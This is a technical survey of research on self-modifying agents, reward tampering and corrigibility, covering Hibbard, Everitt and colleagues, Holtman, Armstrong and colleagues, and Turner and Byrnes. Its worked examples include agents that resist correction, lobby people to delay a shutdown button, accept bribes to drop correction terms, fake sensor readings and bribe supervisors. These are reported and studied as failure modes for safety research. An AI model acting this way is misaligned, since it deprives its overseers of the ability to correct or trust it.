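In "Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents" (2011), Orseau and Ring studied an agent that chooses its own next program at every step, while its hardware stays fixed. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains that the agent values each candidate program by the futures it would lead to, then switches to the one with the highest value. Orseau and Ring did not specify what happens if several programs tie.

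Hibbard added a rule that breaks ties in favor of no change, because he saw no reason for an agent to make the effort of changing itself without any improvement. Schmidhuber's main design also requires a strict improvement, but he described a variant that accepts a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite will not make things worse.

Hibbard proved that an agent following this rule never modifies itself (Proposition 4), assuming a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy brought a strict gain, that policy would have to choose better than the original in at least one situation. But the original policy, by definition, already makes the best available choice in every situation.

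Hibbard's result depends largely on the rule for ties. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues observe that the result also holds for ignorant planners. The ignorant warehouse robot expected a score of 6 whether or not it altered its evaluator, so a rule against pointless changes would be enough to prevent the alteration. The rule would not have stopped the robot from taking the shorter route past the switch, because the saving of 0.05 was a strict gain. Hibbard's model leaves out such cases, since his agent can always combine the better action with its old policy.

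### Theorem 16

Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule and let the agent break ties in any way. They proved that any change a realistic planner then makes to itself is harmless by its original standard (Theorem 16).

Let π₁ be the agent's initial policy, and let πₜ be the policy it has at step t, after any changes it has made to itself. The history h is everything that has happened so far, and $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ is the realistic planner's score, calculated with the original utility function. Suppose that π₁ is optimal by this score, and that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its original utility function depend on its changes to itself. Then at every step

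$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_1(h))$$

Each later policy therefore chooses actions that are exactly as good, by the original standard, as those the initial policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction:

1. The first action is optimal, because π₁ is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that the agent also acts optimally at step t. Its action at that step has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of policy for the next step.
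3. Suppose that it chooses a bad successor, meaning a policy that would act less than optimally after at least one possible observation.
4. The agent could have made the same move in the world and chosen π₁ as its next policy. This would have been at least as good after every observation and strictly better after the one that the successor handles badly.
5. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so choosing π₁ has a strictly higher expected score.
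6. The action at step t was therefore not optimal, which contradicts step 2. The successor must act optimally, and the same argument then applies to its own choice of successor.

Suppose the chess-playing agent is considering a faster program for choosing its moves. After the opponent's usual reply, which has a probability of 0.9, both programs lead to futures worth 8. After a rare reply, which has a probability of 0.1, the old program still leads to a future worth 8, but the new one leads to a future worth 3. The new program has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, compared with 8 for the old one, so the agent keeps the old one. If the new program handled the rare reply equally well, the agent could use either program without harm.

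The same comparison leads a realistic planner to reject the string that makes its utility function always return 1, because its future self would then have no reason to win.

Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Theorem 16 shows that no optimal policy makes a harmful change. This is more useful for safety because designers may not control which optimal policy the agent ends up with.

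The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. Suppose the agent never opens a game by advancing the pawn in front of its king's rook. A new program that plays terribly after this opening does just as well by the original score, so an optimal agent may adopt it. Everitt and colleagues note that this should never affect what the agent does. That is true of a perfect optimiser, but an agent that sometimes tries random moves could play this opening and then play terribly.

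### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires perfect optimisation. Step 6 rules out a bad successor because the agent never accepts even a slightly worse option, but a planner with approximate values might accept one. A later section covers how such errors affect the guarantee.

The agent must also know what each change to itself would do. A chess agent could accidentally reset its utility function by submitting a string whose effect it doesn't know. Everitt and colleagues proposed replacing this assumption with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification.

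The 2016 model leaves out changes made by anyone other than the agent, such as a developer who restores the old utility function. Ring and Orseau allowed the environment to rewrite the agent, but the proof of Theorem 16 does not cover that case. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that a realistic planner will resist correction by people.

The remaining assumption is modification independence. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues divided it into three conditions on the reward function.

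The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the function and respond to what they find. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.

The change to the evaluator must be *uninformative*, meaning that it provides no information about how the world will develop. This condition fails if people's reactions to the change would teach the agent something useful. For example, the warehouse robot might alter its evaluator slightly to find out how closely its supervisor is watching.

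It must also be *state-based*, meaning that the score depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has at the time. The condition fails if designers add a penalty for any change to the reward function. The 2016 paper describes such a penalty as an easy way to prevent dangerous changes, but doesn't use one because it could also block useful changes.

The 2021 analysis includes changes made by users. If all three conditions hold, the only goal a realistic planner can have for its reward function is to preserve it. This allows some change, since a new reward function is acceptable if every policy that is optimal under it was also optimal under the old one. Everitt and colleagues accept that the conditions may not fully hold in many settings, and recommend checking them case by case.

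### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a realistic planner in charge of a car factory. At each of 25 time steps, the planner can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. Unless the planner influences them, people press the button at the end of step 6. The planner can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby them to press it earlier or later.

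The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each step it spends lobbying. If this delays the button press by a full step, the agent can build ten petrol cars in that step instead of ten electric ones, which gains it 10. In the simulations, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever it had any power to cause one. If each lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

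The agent lobbies to stay in the more profitable period. This doesn't involve a change to its reward function, which covers the periods before and after the press from the start. To study changes to the reward function itself, Holtman first added a correction term that makes the agent indifferent to when people press the button. He then let the agent change the reward for electric cars before the press from 1 to another number, without losing any production. When the new number was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the agent was indifferent, because petrol cars would still earn more and it would keep building them. When the number was 2 or higher, it refused. One would expect this from Theorem 16, since the agent rejects only changes that could make its later behaviour worse.

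Holtman then added an imaginary cat that appears just before step 3 and offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and the changed agent then lobbied against the button. In one run with stronger lobbying power, the agent predicted that it would accept the bribe. It spent the first two steps lobbying for an earlier press, which put the changed agent in a position where its actions would score higher under the original reward function.

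The bribe doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because the reward function is no longer private when changing it makes cars appear. The bribe resembles Omohundro's example of the poor system that accepts payment to change its goals.

A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function made the agent much harder to bribe. It turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each car is worth 2, so the first 5,000 only make up for the penalty, and the number needed beyond that is about the same as before. This reward function isn't state-based, and Holtman warns that such a large penalty has side effects. An agent in a more complex world might use a lot of resources to protect its reward function from giant meteorites. An attacker could also threaten to change the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars. The two cars are worth 4 together, so the agent should hand them over if it thinks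 there is more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance that the attacker will carry out the threat.

Holtman's agent predicts the future by running an exact copy of its world's physics. The simulations therefore show in detail what the realistic formula implies, but not whether a trained system would follow it.

### False inputs and Hibbard's remedy

Protecting the evaluator does not stop input tampering, because an evaluator that scores observations gives a convincing false observation the same score as a true one. The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car's current reward function gives this plan a high score, so the car has good reason to keep that function unchanged.

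The Gödel machine has the same weakness if its utility is the sum of the rewards it receives. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this would be a good choice according to its original utility function.

Hibbard's remedy is to score the modelled state of the world instead of observations. He took the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, he could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were fairly happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, so he had reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

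An agent of this type first finds q, the most probable model of the world given its history h. A model can contain hidden states, and z stands for one possible sequence of them. The agent scores each possible sequence and weights the scores by their probabilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable that takes a random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. It can also replace its observation of the variable with anything it chooses, which makes this a small version of the delusion box.

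If the agent watches the variable, it can be certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observation, it must guess blindly and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the observation alone. If Hibbard had scored the guess against the observation instead of the variable, the agent could have overwritten the observation to match its guess and scored 1 every time.

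Agents of this kind usually avoid false observations because they need true ones to estimate the state of the world accurately. This incentive is weaker in a fully predictable world, where an agent with a perfect model has nothing more to learn from observations. Hibbard demonstrated his remedy with two examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He also had to assume that the designers' description of the goal, such as "John Smith is healthy", will match something in the model that the agent learns.

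Hibbard used Proposition 4 to rule out the possibility that the agent would switch to a utility function that rewards delusion, which would make the remedy of little use. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the agent's choice to his own decision not to become a methamphetamine addict. His world model predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges this outcome by his current values.

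Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate world model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This argument doesn't cover a model that is accurate about ordinary tasks and wrong only about tampering. An agent with such a model could work well for a long time before the error mattered.

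### Tampering with beliefs

If an agent scores the world as its own world model represents it, that model becomes a new possible target for tampering. The warehouse robot might be able to alter its world model to represent the bins as full, whereas putting a photograph in front of the camera doesn't help if the robot knows that the bins are still empty.

In Hibbard's framework, an agent never chooses how to form its beliefs. It can't use its present model to work out which other model would predict better. It has to compare models with its past experience, and this happens automatically.

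In the 2021 paper, the world model can change through tampering or further training. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, although nothing in the world has changed.

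The result also depends here on which version of its world model the planner uses to score the future. If it used its later model, it could gain by corrupting that model. A realistic planner uses its present model, so it expects no benefit from deceiving itself and may have reason to keep the model as it is. This protects it from false beliefs, but can also lead it to resist retraining that would make its predictions more accurate. It could accept the retraining if its reward function changed at the same time to suit the new model.

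Even with a stable world model, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues argue that a stable model makes correct interpretation possible in principle, because each belief keeps the same meaning over time.

### Correction, learning and exploration

A planner has the same incentive to protect its evaluator whether the evaluator is good or bad. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a human user. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. An optimal realistic planner avoids the user and collects rocks. It also avoids the squares that would let it alter the function itself.

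A realistic planner may also stop itself from learning what people value. Suppose the warehouse robot's first evaluator rewards only speed, and its designers expect feedback to teach the robot to handle fragile parcels gently. Each update would make the robot slower, which the current evaluator scores as a loss, so the robot has reason to switch off the updates. Everitt and colleagues (2016) expect this problem if learning changes the agent's utility function over time.

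Exploration can suffer in the same way. Even an agent that plans perfectly according to its beliefs may try too few new things to discover that those beliefs are wrong, so designers often make agents act at random on a small share of steps. If the warehouse robot acted at random on 5 per cent of its steps, and a random action scored 0.1 on average instead of 0.6, its total would fall from 6 to 5.75. A realistic planner that could rewrite its own policy would remove the random actions to recover the 0.25, and might never discover a faster way to sort parcels.

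## The view that planners can be built neither to seek nor to resist changes

A realistic planner does not tamper with its reward function, but for the same reason it resists corrections to it. Some researchers think designers can avoid this resistance by changing how the planner scores the future, so that it gains nothing by altering its reward function or by stopping people from altering it.

A planner that maximises observed reward has a motive to tamper with that reward and then, as Bengio and colleagues note, to prevent anyone from switching the planner off. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues try to remove the motive, because they do not expect isolation or encryption to contain such an agent indefinitely. A capable enough agent may find a way round most defences.

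In their framework, an agent has a motive to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it is maximising. They look for motives in diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has no motive to influence the parameters of its reward function if no chain of arrows runs from its actions, through those parameters, to the reward it is maximising. The method can rule motives out but can't confirm them, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

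Designers can remove a planner's incentive to change its own reward model by having it score the future with its current reward function, or by making reward depend on something its actions cannot affect.

### Planning as if the reward function will stay the same

The TI-ignoring agent uses its present reward function and also assumes that this function will govern all its later actions. At each step it does the following:

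1. It reads the current parameters of its reward function.
2. For every policy it could follow, it predicts the states that would result if that policy chose all the remaining actions.
3. It scores those states with the current parameters and takes the first action of the best policy.

At the next step it starts again with whatever parameters are then in place. A TI-considering agent has a harder calculation. It must predict how the parameters will change, then work backwards from the last step to find what each later version of itself would do.

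A change to the parameters could affect the TI-ignoring agent's score only by changing its later behaviour, and the agent plans as if that behaviour won't change. It therefore has no motive to cause or prevent the change, provided that the reward function is private and state-based. Changes don't have to be uninformative, because designers can have the agent assume that its later selves will not see the later reward functions.

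Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 for agents that people need to interrupt. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, an ordinary algorithm, may be naturally TI-ignoring, and that some variants of SARSA, another, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action that looks best, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. If people keep overriding a robot in one aisle, SARSA's estimate of the value of entering that aisle will fall, but Q-learning's need not.

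In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) designed a similar agent with an input terminal through which people can send it a new reward function. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips and the agent has two possible actions. One makes ten paperclips. The other makes none, but enters a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. An agent that scores each step with whatever function the terminal supplies at that step will choose the second action. It would even fight the people who guard the terminal for a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent plans in a model where the terminal's current signal never changes. In that model, the second action makes no paperclips and leaves the reward function as it was, so the agent chooses the first.

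The model is false, so one might expect a clever agent to notice and correct it. Holtman answers a version of this objection for a related agent whose planning model omits the effect of its stop button. The answer is that only the imagined agent in the planning model is trying to maximise the reward function. The real machine carries out whichever action scores best in that model, and nothing in its program rewards it for making the model more accurate.

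The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to the terminal itself, which it could scrap for metal to make more paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. The agent also has an indirect reason to block a stop button if it could make more paperclips by threatening people and its model predicts that threats work better on people who can't reach the button.

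### When the same indifference is a fault

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues had treated this indifference as a danger. Their Theorem 15 compares two policies, π and π̃, which are identical except that after some history h they make different changes to the agent. An ignorant planner gives both the same value:

$$V^{\text{ig},\tilde\pi}(h) = V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h)$$

The next observation depends only on the agent's move in the world, which is the same under both policies. The planner assumes that the policy it is evaluating will choose every later action, however the agent has changed itself. Neither that policy nor the present utility function depends on these changes. The two sums are therefore equal term by term.

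An optimal ignorant planner may thus either modify itself or leave itself unchanged at any step, and some of its optimal policies perform arbitrarily badly by the original utility function. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer because it plans as if the same policy will keep driving afterwards.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about much the same calculation because they assume different things about where changes come from. In the 2016 model, the starting utility function is right and the agent makes all the changes itself, so a change can bring little benefit and may do great harm. In the 2021 example below, the starting reward function is wrong and someone is there to correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

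It also depends on the layout of the task. An indifferent planner does its work in the easiest way, whether or not that leads to changes to itself, as the ignorant warehouse robot did when it took the shorter route. Its designers therefore have to make sure that it receives corrections in the course of its work and does not come across opportunities to damage itself.

The same approach extends to the world model. A realistic planner that scores its own beliefs may resist retraining of its world model, but a TI-ignoring version has no incentive to influence that model as long as it is private and the reward function stays fixed.

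### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring planner doesn't resist corrections, but doesn't prepare for them. If it expects the user to switch its goal from rocks to diamonds tomorrow, it will still spend today moving rocks. An agent that treats its reward function as something to learn can plan for both possibilities, as long as it has no way to steer what it learns.

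Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what building such a planner requires. Their agent maximises reward according to the function it will have learned by the end of the interaction. Like the hedonistic planner, it scores its actions with a later evaluator, so whether it seeks or resists changes depends on whether its actions can affect what that evaluator will be.

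Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and medicine yields 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. Three sets of beliefs about the parents give three different results:

- The parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The learning process is *uninfluenceable*.
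- All four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the child can't push the expected result either way. The process is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
- The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks a career by picking a parent, so the process is *riggable*.

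Formally, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, μ a possible environment, and ξ the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after each history. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

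The history matters only as evidence about the environment. The process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn has the same expected value under every policy.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

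The main theorem gives a partial converse, showing that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour. However, the equivalent process may be one that no designer would choose. In the second version of the parents example, it gives the child a goal of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would say "banker".

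A riggable process can lead an agent to choose actions that are worse by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 in the third version, the child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from doing so and only 1 from asking the father. But whether the child wanted to be a banker or a doctor, it would have been better off without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when this kind of certain loss occurs under some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages.

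### Direct Bayesian learning

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact. The agent starts with a prior, which gives the probability that each candidate function is correct, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback if a given candidate is correct. It then updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to its designers wanting speed and 30 per cent to their wanting gentle handling. Working fast is worth 0.6 a step if they want speed and 0.1 if they want gentleness. Working gently is worth 0.2 if they want speed and 0.5 if they want gentleness. If the robot never asks, its best choice is to work fast, which is worth 0.45 a step on average, or 4.5 in total with γ = 0.9. If it uses one step to ask a truthful supervisor, it can work in the right way from then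 on. That is worth 0.57 a step on average, or 5.13 in total after the one-step delay, so it asks.

Now suppose the robot could bribe the supervisor to say "speed" with no loss beyond the delay. A robot that adopts the supervisor's answer as its goal expects 0.6 a step, or 5.4 after the delay, so it offers the bribe. A robot that learns directly treats a bought answer as carrying no information about what the designers want. After a bribe it would still expect 0.45 a step, or 4.05 after the delay, so it asks honestly.

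Under conditions like those for the TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only motive regarding feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn along each predicted future and score that future accordingly. They point out that a programmer could easily infer the best guess from the feedback so far and score every predicted future with it, which would produce a TI-ignoring agent instead.

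### Value reinforcement learning

The honest robot used one consistent set of beliefs to predict the supervisor's answer and to interpret it. In their work on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter show what can go wrong when an agent uses a different set of beliefs for each task, and they propose a constraint to prevent it.

The agent learns a utility function from reward and has two sets of beliefs, B and C. It uses B to predict the reward it will observe, including the effects of any tampering with its sensor. It uses C to infer which utility function is the true one, treating an observed reward as the true utility of the current state. In an untampered state, B and C give the same probabilities for each reward. If the agent fixes its sensor at 1, B correctly predicts a reward of 1, but under C the agent would treat that 1 as evidence about the true utility function.

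In a chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without a constraint, the agent chooses to lose and fix its sensor at 1. The false reading then makes the agent certain that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1. In general, the unconstrained agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

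The constraint allows only *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state s that could follow such an action, and every reward r,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any such action is its expected utility, averaged over the utility functions that the agent considers possible:

$$V(a) = \sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

The agent's calculation no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as seeing milk in the fridge should change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, while deciding to look should not. The constraint rules out the equivalent of holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

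Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could move to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent chose only from consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings all left the sensor working correctly. It derived its beliefs about utility functions from the B probabilities in two states that the experimenters knew to be untampered.

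This checks the mathematics on a small case where the agent already knows the result of every action. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open the case of longer interactions and how closely B and C must match. The constraint also allows some false signals. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because the true reward would also be 0. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor in this way, but it could do so by accident.

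### The reward function that a safe policy would have produced

The other form of uninfluenceable learning takes an ordinary, influenceable process and uses the result it would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed policy that the designers consider safe. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope during the next hour, it can write its own. If you tell it to maximise the function that someone would have written had you never switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been written.

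In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent predicts what would happen under each plan. It then uses everything it would know by the end to infer which reward functions the safe policy would have led to, and uses those hypothetical functions to score the states the plan would lead to. Its actions can change the states but not the hypothetical functions. Its only incentive to influence the real reward function is to make it a better guide to the hypothetical one.

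Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the agent's starting position, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent's reward function is an equal mixture of the banker's and doctor's until it asks a parent, and then it adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer defines its correct career.

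| What the parents would say | Standard agent: reward it expects | Standard agent: reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer that was already certain, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second, the standard agent avoids both parents because their answer would replace its mixed goal with the less rewarding one. The warehouse robot that stays out of a strict supervisor's aisle does the same. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career.

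Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup, so these agents did learn by trial and error. But Q-learning is model-free, and there were only 36 combinations of location and belief, so the agents could learn the consequences of asking by repetition instead of predicting them.

### Rocks and diamonds

To compare the designs directly, Everitt and colleagues used the grid of rocks and diamonds from the previous section, in which the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and at every step it observes a reward of

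$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers intend $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to be 1 and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ to be −1. Each parameter has a tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile switches that parameter between −1 and 1. Stepping on the user's square sets both parameters to their intended values. The designers rely on the agent neither to avoid the user nor to step on the parameter tiles.

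| Design | Reward function it plans with | User's square | Parameter tiles | Collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The one in force at each later step | May use it | Uses them to make both parameters 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Its present one | Avoids it | Avoids them | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Its present one | Does not avoid it | Does not change them | Diamonds |
| Direct learning | Its estimate of the intended one | Visits as soon as possible | No reason to use them | Diamonds |
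| Counterfactual | The one the safe policy would have produced | No need to visit | No reason to use them | Diamonds |

Much of this is due to the layout. The agent starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below, so walking round the user takes two extra steps. The TI-considering agent takes the detour to preserve its reward function. The TI-ignoring agent also plans to collect rocks at first, but it predicts no benefit from the detour. It walks over the user's square, receives the correction and plans to collect diamonds from then on.

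If the user stood in a far corner, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and might collect rocks for the whole episode. It would step on any parameter tile that lay on its shortest route. A direct learner would cross the grid to reach the user if the information were worth the journey.

Visiting the user doesn't by itself show that an agent has good intentions. The standard agent can reach its preferred parameters in four steps by stepping on the user's square, which sets diamonds to 1, and then on the rock tile, which switches rocks back to 1.

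The direct learner behaves as shown only if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. The counterfactual agent must already have explored the grid and learned how the user makes corrections. Its safe policy is to go to the user and stay there.

All five rows describe what an optimal agent of each type would do. Everitt and colleagues derived them from the definitions and trained no agents. Opryshko and colleagues later trained agents in a variant of this grid. They note that the earlier theoretical work on using current values to judge changes included no practical evaluation.

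### Objections

Direct learning depends heavily on its prior and likelihood. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to that function, and the designers have to specify the relationship. Suppose the agent in the grid starts out 95 per cent sure that rocks are the goal, and the user tells it to collect diamonds. If its likelihood treats the user as right 99 per cent of the time, its confidence in diamonds rises to 84 per cent. If that figure is 80 per cent, its confidence rises only to 17 per cent, and it keeps collecting rocks. Ignoring the user would be sensible if the correction were unreliable, but the agent can't tell whether its likelihood is wrong.

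A common likelihood assumes that people usually, though not always, act in ways that serve their goals. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, because a corrupted message may not resemble anything a person would choose to say.

The counterfactual design doesn't require a specified likelihood if the agent can learn how people change its reward function and if they would respond the same way under the safe policy. But an agent with this design can ignore corrections for a different reason. If the warehouse robot invents a way of stacking parcels that crushes the bottom layer, the supervisor will tell it to stop. Had the robot followed a safe policy of standing still, it would have crushed no parcels and the supervisor would not have complained, so it may treat the correction as irrelevant to its goal.

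Both kinds of learner have a motive to gather information, which a TI-ignoring agent lacks. Gathering information is usually welcome, but an agent could also interrogate the user by force. The results on uninfluenceable learning don't rule this out, because they cover only steering what is learned, not learning faster by harmful means. However, a learner that is unsure of its future goal may take more care to avoid side effects, since it could later find that it has destroyed something valuable.

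Uninfluenceable learning can also require a lot of computation. A direct learner has to simulate its own learning along every predicted future, and a counterfactual agent has to model a second history that never happened. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't have to do either, but optimising for a hypothetical future may restrict how designers can train it.

Armstrong and colleagues add that designers must settle a great deal in advance. If the rule is to ask a parent, the agent needs precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". A process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem because people are most likely to need to modify it when the original definition turns out to be wrong.

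To deal with this, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent then has no motive to stop people from replacing the process. If learning goes wrong, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

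## The view that it depends on what the agent has learned to value

Training produces the evaluator that an agent uses to score plans. Depending on the agent's history, the evaluator may give high scores to plans that put parcels in bins, win a supervisor's approval or raise a number in memory. Two planners running the same program could therefore treat the same chance to tamper in opposite ways. AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes argue that neither tampering nor self-preservation follows from the design alone.

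Critics of this view reply that training pushes the evaluator towards valuing the reward signal, whatever it valued at first. The two sides disagree about whether that training continues, whether the agent ever tries tampering, and what input the evaluator receives.

### Reward as a cause of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people confuse what reward does to an agent with what the agent pursues. Reward makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. A person who eats a good slice of pizza becomes more likely to repeat thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", few of which are about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

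He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of finding and binning rubbish. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and might stop tidying up. A robot that cares about tidying therefore leaves the button alone, much as the realistic planner does, although nobody wrote down the robot's values.

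Quintin Pope, who Turner says helped develop the argument, remarked that the robot would probably still want to control the button to stop people from changing its values. Turner's reason for not expecting tampering is therefore also a reason to expect the robot to resist correction.

Critics object that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice, because an agent that tried every action at least once, as they require, would soon destroy itself.

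Turner limited the essay to model-free methods such as REINFORCE. He expected to reach similar conclusions about many model-based agents, but not about AIXI, which searches directly for reward. He suspected that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of search while it acts.

### Learned desires in a planning agent

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) applies a similar argument to planners. His agent can learn only from rewards it has received and can't look up the true reward for an imagined future.

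Byrnes describes this system as an agent with desires and a "little demon", the learning algorithm, that edits them. If the agent expects 10 points from an event and the reward turns out to be −5, the algorithm changes the agent's desires to narrow the gap. The algorithm doesn't understand the world, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as adjusting the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The planner pursues whatever desires it currently has, and the algorithm uses the reward signal to change them.

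An agent that learns about its own reward signal may come to desire it. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, a desire for more reward other things being equal, from a *strong* one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He expects at most the weak kind, because food, friendship and much else also get credit for past rewards.

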